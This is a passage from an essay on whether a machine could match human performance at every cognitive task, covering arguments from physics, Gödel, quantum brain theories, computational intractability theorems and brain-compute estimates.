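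The principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system is less obvious than it looks, because classical physics violates it. In Newton's world a ball can sit at any point along a line, and there are more such points than possible starting tapes for Turing's machine, even though both are infinite. The machine can therefore approximate the ball's motion but can't simulate every case perfectly. Deutsch responded by describing a universal quantum computer and arguing that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A quantum computer can do some jobs faster than an ordinary computer, but it can't compute any function of whole numbers that Turing's machine can't. Premise 2 requires only simulation to any chosen accuracy, so an ordinary computer would be enough, though it might be extremely slow.

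Deutsch said that his principle is a claim about the world and could be false. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A physical device that always gives the right answer is still logically possible. A theory that predicted such a device would be testable, because it would be wrong if the device classified a program as endless and the program then stopped. Deutsch compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation can refute but which a well-tested theory could contradict. So known physics supports premise 2, but nobody has proved it.

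### How much a brain can hold

The physicist Stephen Wolfram gave conditions under which universal computers could simulate any physical system. According to *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, he required space to have finitely many dimensions, and matter to store information at a finite density and transmit it at a finite rate. The limit on density matters because a quantity with infinitely many meaningful digits could store information that no program can compute. Deutsch cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed that the digits of a single physical constant could encode answers to questions that Turing's machine can't decide. A brain with access to such a constant might outperform every computer.

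There is good reason to think that brains don't have infinite storage. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein imagined dropping an object into a black hole. If the object had too much entropy, a measure of how many internal arrangements it could have, the total entropy of the world would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, gives the resulting limit for an object of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. In bits, it is

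I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Take a brain of 1.5 kg as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 cm. Its energy, by E = mc², is about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules, and ħc is about 3.16 × 10⁻²⁶ joule-metres, so

I ≤ (2π × 0.067 × 1.35 × 10¹⁷) / (3.16 × 10⁻²⁶ × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

Wikipedia's *Bekenstein bound* gets the same figure and adds that a brain therefore has fewer than about 10^(7.8 × 10⁴¹) possible states. Bekenstein's limit applies to complete, isolated objects with weak gravity, but blood and nerve signals flow in and out of a living brain. Drawing a larger sphere around the whole person and the room raises the number but leaves it finite.

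If a brain has finitely many distinguishable states, as Bekenstein's limit implies, and doesn't live forever, its possible responses to its possible inputs make up a finite list. A program could reproduce that list by looking up each entry, as in Maudlin's giant table. In this strict sense, some program could reproduce a mortal brain's behaviour even if the brain obeyed a law of physics that no computer could follow. But the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store the table. A machine that fits in the universe could reproduce the brain's behaviour only if that behaviour follows from rules short enough to program. The reason to think it does is the success of physical laws rather than Bekenstein's limit.

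Bekenstein's limit of 2.6 × 10⁴² bits is little use to an engineer, because a bag of water with the same mass and radius as a brain has the same limit. Nearly all of E is energy locked up in the mass of atoms, which plays no part in thinking. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) gives an estimate that may be more useful, the storage needed to map every synapse (a junction where one neuron passes signals to another). If 86 billion neurons have 10,000 connections each, there are about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, because each synapse joins two neurons. At 14 bytes per synapse, enough to identify the neurons and endings it joins, the map takes 6 petabytes, or 6 million gigabytes. Other assumptions give 0.14 to 95 petabytes. Bekenstein's limit is about 3 × 10²⁴ times the largest of these. Even the map may contain far more than intelligence requires, or leave out something essential about how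 synapses work.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Penrose communicated Deutsch's paper to the Royal Society, which published it. Four years later, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. The philosopher John Lucas had made a similar argument in 1961, and both arguments relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could mechanically derive every provable statement. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, G would be false, and F would also prove the opposite of G, because it can check its own proofs. A consistent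 F therefore never proves G, which means that G is true. Penrose's argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that some program F produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians can see to be true.
2. The mathematicians' reasoning is sound, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F never produces its own sentence G.
4. The mathematicians follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
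5. They can therefore see something that F can't produce, which contradicts the supposition, so no such program exists.

The standard objection is to step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematicians have to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to be their own reasoning. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If human reasoning is such a system, people, like the program, can prove the conditional statement but not G itself.

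People don't know that their reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest logicians, spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on principles that seemed evident to him. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. Penrose has answered that such mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can find and correct them. But a history of corrected mistakes doesn't prove that none remain, and a program can revise its conclusions too.

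Critics have also constructed a sentence for Lucas: "Lucas cannot assert the truth of this statement." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody concludes from this that his mind is inferior. A machine's inability to prove its own Gödel sentence is an equally weak reason to think it will fail at a task that people can do.

### Quantum effects in the brain

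Even if Penrose's argument worked, it wouldn't identify the process in the brain that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics can't provide such a process, because Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only the functions that Turing's machine can. Penrose therefore proposes new physics. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states, and Penrose thinks that gravity makes large superpositions collapse into a single state in a way that no program can calculate. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, locate this process in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In their theory, the proteins are in superpositions of different shapes, which collapse together after up to half a second.

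The superposition has to survive until then, which is hard in a warm, wet brain. Every molecule that bumps into a quantum object carries away information about which state the object is in, and this destroys the superposition. Physicists call this process decoherence. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. A single collision with any of them is enough to end the superposition. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates that this superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, and thoughts take longer, so Tegmark concluded that the brain isn't a quantum computer in any way that matters to thinking.

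Hameroff and the physicists Hagan and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. They agreed that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely, but said that their theory doesn't use them. They also objected that, for microtubules, Tegmark had analysed a disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas their theory involves atomic nuclei shifted by roughly their own width, which is some ten million times smaller. They noted that under Tegmark's formula superpositions last less time at lower temperatures, when experience suggests the reverse. After correcting for these and other differences, they calculated that the superpositions would last much longer than Tegmark had found.

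| Superposition | Estimate from | Time it survives |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron both firing and not firing | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s |
| A disturbance in two places on a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ s |
| Microtubule proteins in two shapes | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s |
| The same, inside a protective gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s |

Only the time in the last row is long enough for most thinking, and it depends on a gel of the protein actin forming around the microtubules and ordering the water nearby. Gels like this do form in neurons, but the idea that they protect superpositions is a proposal that Hagan and colleagues did not test by measurement. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber found the Penrose–Hameroff theory incompatible with decoherence, but thought Tegmark had gone too far in dismissing every quantum account of the brain.

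This dispute matters less to the argument from physics than the enormous gap between the numbers suggests. If Tegmark is right, Penrose's mechanism fails. If Hagan and colleagues are right, the brain may contain long-lived superpositions, but a computer can simulate those, however slowly. Only Penrose's proposed rule for how they collapse would contradict premise 2, and neither calculation is evidence for that rule.

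### Minds too complex for mathematics

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue, without relying on new physics, that the brain is a complex system and that no mathematics can model such systems well enough. Rapaport (2023), Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, breaks their argument into three steps in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*: the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, this requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and such models are impossible for complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

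They use "complex system" to mean one that is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many times or places lose essential information, and non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is a good example. A joke from an hour ago can change the meaning of the next sentence, and the average of a thousand other conversations is a poor guide to any particular one.

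Rapaport first objects to how Landgrebe and Smith use the word "impossible". They say they mean it in the mathematical sense, as in Turing's result about the halting problem, but they give no comparable proof. They repeatedly show only that no known method works, then write as if no method could. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution needed to invent new mathematics for the task. Rapaport points out that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, though their descendants invented it.

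He also denies that the model has to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to have a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that causes fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Human abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall within that range. People also manage with partial models of the world, and could hardly do otherwise, since anyone who tried to take account of everything would never act.

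Landgrebe and Smith reply in advance that approximations will fail because their errors grow exponentially. This is a serious problem for prediction, but a model can behave realistically without predicting accurately. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day two months from now, because tiny errors in today's measurements will have grown too large by then, yet their models still produce realistic storms and cold fronts. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the person it was copied from, and be useless for predicting what that person will say, but still think perfectly well. The original brain would presumably diverge too, if someone could run the same morning twice with one molecule out of place.

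In hindsight, the weakest step is the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to build such a machine. Developers built language models without writing equations for the brain. Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately throughout any conversation. GPT-4.5's success in the 2025 Turing test makes it hard to believe that developers couldn't even begin, though the test's conversations were too short to refute the claim about *any* conversation. The intractability argument of van Rooij and colleagues instead concerns the computation needed to build such a system.

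### Doing the task without having the mind

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker would find faultless, all without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it handles symbols by their shape alone. He concluded that running a program can't be enough to give something a mind, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet.

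Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right, but the argument from physics can hold even if he was. He stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, then asked whether a system that matches people at the task also understands. His target was "strong AI", the claim that a suitable program has a mind, rather than "weak AI", the claim that it can act intelligently. He also agreed that people are machines of a kind, writing that "our bodies with our brains" are machines.

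Simulated storms don't get anyone wet because rain is water, and the simulation produces only numbers. But many cognitive tasks produce information. A valid proof is still valid if a simulated mathematician writes it, and a simulated chess player's checkmate still ends the game. Rapaport similarly says that an emulation of something that consists of information can be the real thing.

The argument also applies to therapy, where having felt grief may help. If grief makes human therapists better by changing what they notice and say, then by premise 1 it does so through physical events in the brain. A good enough simulation would include those events and produce the same words. Whether the simulation feels anything is a separate question. If grief makes no difference to what therapists do, lacking it can't make a machine worse at the job.

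Deutsch himself has doubts about judging intelligence from performance. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test for AGI proposed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by saying that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software. He thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into outputs, and that we know from people's histories that they are general intelligences. This is a good objection to short tests with fixed questions. It is a weaker objection to premise 3, because choosing a problem and working on it for ten years is also behaviour, which an observer would see if they watched for long enough.

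### The same computation in another material

Premises 2 and 3 together lead to substrate independence, which Tegmark defends. A person can add 17 and 25 on an abacus, on paper or on a phone and get 42 each time, although beads, ink and silicon have little in common. The material only has to hold distinguishable states for long enough and change them according to the right rules. A bowl of soup can't do this because any pattern stirred into it soon disappears.

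The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to brains in *Mind Children* (1988). He imagined a robot surgeon that works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replacing each one with a computer that sends the same signals to the layers that remain. If each replacement does send the same signals, the patient will go on talking as before throughout the operation. The story is useful because a critic has to say at which layer the patient's abilities would begin to fail, and why. If the critic answers that neurons also respond to hormones or to the chemistry of the surrounding fluid, the replacements have to account for those as well, which makes the task harder but not different in kind. The story doesn't prove that anyone could build the replacements.

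Different materials can run the same computation at very different speeds, though, and premise 3 has to include timing among the outputs. Because of Deutsch's proviso about time, premise 2 doesn't guarantee that a computer will keep up with a brain. The brain shows that some arrangement of matter can do everything a brain does at a brain's speed, but not that silicon can. But Tegmark notes that fast neurons can fire over a thousand times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Whether this millionfold advantage is enough depends on how much of the brain's detail a simulation has to include, which nobody knows.

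### Whether thinking needs a living body

Dreyfus emphasized bodily know-how. Later writers went further and argued that a mind grows out of a living thing's effort to stay alive. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described cognition as something a creature does with its body in its surroundings, rather than the processing of symbols inside its head. On such views, a computer in a rack lacks most of what makes people intelligent, however accurately it simulates neurons.

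Some of this is compatible with the argument from physics. Premise 1 includes the body, and if posture, hunger and heartbeat affect how people think, a simulation has to include them too. It may also need an environment, since a simulated brain with nothing to see or touch wouldn't develop as a child's does.

A robot body would answer the part of the objection about sensing and acting. If skill comes from practice in the world, a robot with cameras and hands could practise for years. It could learn how heavy a full kettle is by lifting one, and it could find a leaking pipe instead of describing where leaks usually are. Present robots may be clumsy, but that is an engineering problem and doesn't show that such a robot is impossible.

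No robot body would satisfy someone who thinks being alive is what counts. A robot can run low on power and avoid damage, but it doesn't grow or maintain itself by metabolism. Landgrebe and Smith make a related argument that machines are not alive and that nobody can engineer life, because living things are also complex systems. Rapaport doubts that the conclusion follows even if nobody can model life completely, since building an emulation may not require a complete model.

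For premise 3, the critic also has to name a task that a living body can do and a lifeless one with the same senses, movements and internal signals can't. Fear of death may make a climber more careful, but it does so by changing where the climber puts each foot, and a robot could place its feet the same way. If being alive makes a difference that never affects what the climber does, that difference may matter a great deal to whether the robot has a mind, but it doesn't affect whether the robot can climb.

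### Possible, by no particular route

The argument gives good reason to believe that a machine could match people at every cognitive task, because the objections either depend on unconfirmed physics or concern something other than performance. But it gives almost no guidance on how to build one beyond copying a brain. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging a whole human brain with the method used for the fruit fly's would take 17 million years. Newer X-ray techniques might reduce this to a few years, but researchers would still have to turn the images into a working model. In 2005, a simulation with about as many neurons as a human brain took 50 days on 27 processors to compute one second of activity. Computers have become much faster since, but that simulation used highly simplified neurons, and its size alone didn't make it intelligent.

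Copying may also be the wrong approach, as it was for aircraft, which don't flap their wings. The argument doesn't settle whether there is a shortcut. Deutsch thinks nobody has found one, but he still argued that AGI is inevitable, though very hard, according to *Knowledge creation and its risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of a discussion in Cambridge. The laws of physics alone don't make AGI inevitable, because people also have to keep working on the problem, without being stopped, until they solve it.

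## Whether a possible machine can also be built

A program that can hold any conversation is easy to describe. Scott Aaronson described one in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). People exchange a limited number of bits before they are satisfied that someone else has a mind, and Aaronson generously set the limit at 10²⁰. One could list every possible conversation up to that length and write a sensible next reply beside each. The list is finite, so a computer with enough memory could use it to pass any written test within the limit. The philosopher Ned Block used a table like this in 1981 to argue that passing such a test doesn't require intelligence, and Maudlin used his giant table to make the same point. Aaronson concluded that because such a program is possible in principle, anyone who thinks no program could pass must be making a claim about its size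 or the computing resources it would need.

The table would be enormous. Suppose a judge types with 26 letters, a space, a comma, a full stop and a question mark, and opens with "What did you have for breakfast today, and was it good?" That line has 55 characters, and there are 30⁵⁵, or about 1.7 × 10⁸¹, possible lines of that length. The table must have an entry for each of them, including the gibberish, so answering just the first question would take more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. For Aaronson's full 10²⁰ bits, the number of entries is 2 to the power 10²⁰, which has about 30 billion billion digits.

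People use small tables of this kind all the time. Someone who has memorized the product of two numbers uses memory to save computation, as *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out. This doesn't work for conversation because each extra character makes the table 30 times larger.

Computer scientists classify methods by how fast the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the problem. A method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps for a problem of size 100. A machine that does a billion steps a second finishes them in a thousandth of a second, but it would need 40 trillion years to solve a problem of the same size with a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. Growth like *n*³, with a fixed power, is polynomial, and problems with a polynomial method count as tractable. Growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. Aaronson considers the speculation that nothing much better than the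 table exists, so that any program able to hold a long conversation would need exponential resources. If that were true, simulating a person would be hopeless in practice.

There is no good evidence for the speculation that no compact program can hold a conversation, and the brain is evidence against it. A brain holds conversations with roughly 10¹¹ neurons, so if it is in effect an ordinary computer, a compact program exists. A proof of the speculation is also a long way off, because mathematicians can't yet prove much simpler statements of the same kind. The most famous is P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. For example, checking that 43 × 37 = 1591 is easier than finding those factors from 1591. Most experts believe that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time,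 but nobody has proved it.

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a more worrying version to Aaronson, in which a compact program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a person efficiently, but no person could write the program.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues formalised a worry like Kalai's as a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like machine by learning from records of human behaviour. Ingenia's records are perfect, unlike the internet text that real engineers use. Each record pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, and Ingenia can draw more at will. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that cognition is computation, so some program that behaves as people do must exist.

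Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*. A program that picks behaviours at random therefore scores |B_s| / |B|. The margin ε(n) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

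This is a very low bar. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people would show 5 of them, random choice succeeds 0.5% of the time, and a program that succeeded 0.6% of the time could qualify. Ingenia needs only a small chance of finding such a program, provided that this chance doesn't shrink too fast either. Van Rooij and colleagues set the bar low on purpose, to argue that if even this task is intractable, the real one must be harder.

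Their proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A solver can draw examples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most *k* bits gets every label right, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than

1 / 2^(n^(1−δ))

where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. (With *n* = 1,000 and δ = ½, that is less than one in three billion.) The solver has to say which. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The argument then runs as follows:

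1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method M for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and feed its examples to M, as if the strings were situations and the labels were what people did in them.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

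This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast solution exists, M can't exist either. (Strictly, this assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for programs that use random numbers. That is unproven, but few computer scientists would quarrel with it.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any system engineers produce in the near future will be a "decoy", and that AI will remain "off by light-years" however much better it gets. They argue that building language, perception and reasoning separately wouldn't help, because anyone who could then join the parts tractably would have a tractable way of building the whole. They also argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without a tractable procedure for producing it, and that their theorem rules one out.

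### Bright pictures and secret keys

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap at step 2. Ingenia's method only has to work on records of human behaviour, but the proof feeds it examples that any fast process can generate. M might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those other examples, and then there is no contradiction. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues do require M to succeed "regardless of the distribution" of the examples. That makes the proof valid, but it changes the task to learning anything at all from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that no method can do that.

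Guerzhoy shows how large the gap is by applying the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels in ImageNet". The proof would then show that no feasible method can learn to label the photographs even slightly better than chance, but in 2012 a neural network chose the right one of 1,000 labels more than half the time.

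Guerzhoy adds an obviously easy task, sorting bright images from dark ones, to answer anyone who still insists that labelling photographs is intractable and the network just got lucky. Each picture has 100 × 100 grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, and it counts as bright if the average is at least 128. There are about 10 to the power 24,082 such pictures, and a learner can see only a tiny fraction of them. But changing one pixel moves the average by at most 0.0255, so pictures that look alike nearly always have the same label. A learner that gives each pixel a weight and adjusts the weights after every mistake will soon sort most new pictures correctly.

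Suppose the labels come from a cryptographic hash function with a secret key, which scrambles each picture into a string of bits, and the label is the first bit. The program that does this is short and fast. But changing a single pixel flips the label about half the time, so a learner can't use the pictures it has seen to predict the next label. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and cryptographers know of no method of finding it that is much faster than trying them all.

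Both tasks fit the theorem's description, because in each a fast process produces the examples and a small program labels them all correctly. The theorem implies that no single method can learn all such tasks, but it leaves open which of them are hard. Whether a machine can learn human behaviour therefore depends on whether that behaviour is more like the pictures or the hash.

Most human behavior seems to have structure, as the pictures do. Chess players obey the rules of chess, speakers mostly put words in an order that others can follow, and people in similar situations tend to do similar things. A learner with the right inductive bias can exploit these regularities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that every claim about general learning presupposes some structure of this kind.

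A defender of the theorem could reply that people can follow any algorithm, including a hash function, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. They can do it with pencil and paper, but then the data may include the written steps and the computer code for the algorithm. If the hash function uses a key that stays secret, the machine will fail to predict what the person writes. Every other person will fail too, so it would be odd to require this prediction of a machine that only has to match humans.

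Van Rooij points out, in a post on X that Guerzhoy cites, that the theorem covers only sources of examples that a fast process can generate, not every source. But those sources include the hash function and a process that produces strings no human would ever write, so the restriction brings the theorem no closer to human behaviour. Guerzhoy allows that someone might repair the proof, but this would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

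Guerzhoy lists his rebuttal as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, where the theorem had appeared. Van Rooij and Guest maintain their position. In a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, they warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij as saying that even with "astronomical levels of resources", companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition. It cites their earlier research for this and offers no answer to Guerzhoy. Guest separately argues there that tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. That is a good reason not to mistake a language model for a theory of the mind, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can match people's performance, since a tide table can predict high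 water correctly without explaining it.

### Hard in the worst case

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular puzzle hard because it belongs to a hard family. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of yes or no for each of many variables can meet every condition on a list. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves at most two variables. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so someone with a real problem has to find out whether theirs is one of them.

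Aaronson gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no two sharing a hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but the SAT programs of 2011, given the problem as a list of conditions, tried one arrangement after another and would have needed an exponential number of steps. Aaronson thought at the time that people might keep this kind of advantage in problems with a high-level pattern, such as proving theorems or designing algorithms. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that advantage hard to believe in now.

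*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the present as "Optiland", where AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring while secret codes stay unbroken. One would expect this if most problems people care about resemble the bright pictures, and the codes are hard because cryptographers designed them to be.

The theorem's low bar also lets us compare it with experience. What a person writes next is human behaviour, and even small language models predict it thousands of times better than a random guess among 100,000 tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that learning may be feasible for simple situations, where *n* is small, but that the computation required explodes at human levels of complexity. But a theorem about growth doesn't fix the point at which the explosion starts. Language models now take in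 texts as long as several novels, and on average they predict the next word better when they have more text. If the computation needed to learn from people grew as the theorem suggests, we would expect these models to have run into trouble by now.

This doesn't prove that a machine can learn everything people do. A system can predict most words well and still fail badly at the few that matter, such as the step in a proof that introduces the new idea. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that AI systems often look more human in casual use than in rigorous tests. But those failures are evidence about particular systems, and the theorem doesn't add to that evidence.

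### Evolution's example

People who think AGI is feasible usually point out that nature has already produced general intelligence, and that it runs on little energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Over twenty years, long enough for a person to become able to hold a job, that comes to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, a third of the electricity an average American household uses in one year.

Growing up closely resembles Ingenia's task. A child sees a small and messy sample of human behaviour and learns to behave like a person, far better than chance. Children do start with a brain that evolution has prepared for the job, and they can act and be corrected, whereas Ingenia only collects records. But van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, which would include simulating a newborn brain and bringing it up. If cognition is computation, as they grant, a feasible method of learning to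 be human-like seems to exist, since children use one, but engineers don't have a description of it.

Evolution produced human minds without understanding how they work. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that anyone who thinks minds are physical but that producing them is intractable must therefore accept either that P = NP or that human minds are an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such an accident.

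The dilemma leaves out a possibility that Guerzhoy himself raised against the theorem. A problem can be intractable in general while a particular case of it is merely difficult. Evolution had to produce minds only once, on one planet, so its success is compatible with P ≠ NP. But that success is evidence against the idea that making a mind is hopeless for any physical process.

How strongly the brain's evolution supports the view that such a machine can be built depends on how hard evolution had to search. Aaronson notes that a tornado in a junkyard could assemble a Boeing 747, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution, by contrast, keeps partial successes and builds on them, and in simulations it often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Gödel wasn't convinced that this was enough. In a 1972 letter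 to the logician Hao Wang, he predicted a mathematical theorem showing that physical laws were absurdly unlikely to form a human body within geological time. No such theorem has appeared, but Aaronson admits that nobody can calculate from first principles whether four billion years was a reasonable time for a brain to evolve.

A selection effect also weakens the simple argument from our own existence. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10³⁰, anyone who asks how likely it was will be living on a planet where it happened. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this effect in a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Other animals provide better evidence. Octopuses solve puzzles and crows make tools, and the last ancestor we share with octopuses was probably something like a worm, more than 500 million years ago. Our own existence didn't require octopuses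 to become clever, so it looks as though evolution can get from worms to problem-solving without extraordinary luck. The step from there to language and mathematics happened only once, as far as anyone knows, and might have required such luck.

Even without luck, evolution's search may have been enormous. In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had together performed about 10⁴¹ operations. A million of today's AI chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would need about three trillion years to do as many, so engineers could not feasibly rerun evolution. But they can aim at a goal, which evolution couldn't, and they can start from what it produced. Language models learn from text written by people with evolved brains, so their developers skip much of the search, though nobody knows how much.

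### What a brain's worth of computing costs

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined whether present hardware could run the right program, if somebody had it, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods is to count signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and neurons fire perhaps once a second on average, often less, so roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetical operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it would have to perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

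Another method starts from the brain's energy supply. By a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing more operations than that. It is probably doing far fewer, since cells are nowhere near perfectly efficient. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance at tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

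Nvidia's H100, a chip on sale since 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that neural networks commonly use, and it draws up to 700 watts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip does as much arithmetic as a brain but uses 35 times the power. If the brain does 10²¹ operations a second, matching it would take a million chips and 700 megawatts, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Using that much hardware to do one accountant's work would be ruinously expensive, but a determined company could build it.

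The comparison makes the chip look more capable than it is, because it covers only arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing Nowinski's 6-petabyte map of the synapses would take 75,000 of them, and data would have to move between the chips fast enough to keep up. A machine that does what a brain does may need far less than the full map, but Carlsmith's estimate doesn't settle that. A neuron may also do more between signals than the first method allows for.

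The figures for learning are harder for the optimists to explain. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in twenty years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, some thirty times as many. GPT-4 knew more facts than any twenty-year-old but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. If Carlsmith's figure is roughly right, GPT-4 didn't fall short of a person for lack of computing power. Its developers were missing something about how to use that power, and more chips may or may not make up for it.

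### What a sceptic can still claim

Aaronson concluded in 2011 that someone who opposes AI in principle has two options. One is to accept, as Searle does, that a machine might pass every test, but deny that this makes it a mind. The other is to conjecture, without much hope of proving it, that writing or running a program that could pass would take astronomical resources.

The conjecture about running the program is weak. It requires brains to do some task that ordinary computers can't do efficiently, and nobody has found such a task. The problems that complexity theorists call intractable, such as factoring enormous numbers, are at least as hard for people as for machines. A critic would need a task that is easy for people but exponentially hard for any program, and would have to explain why no faster program could exist.

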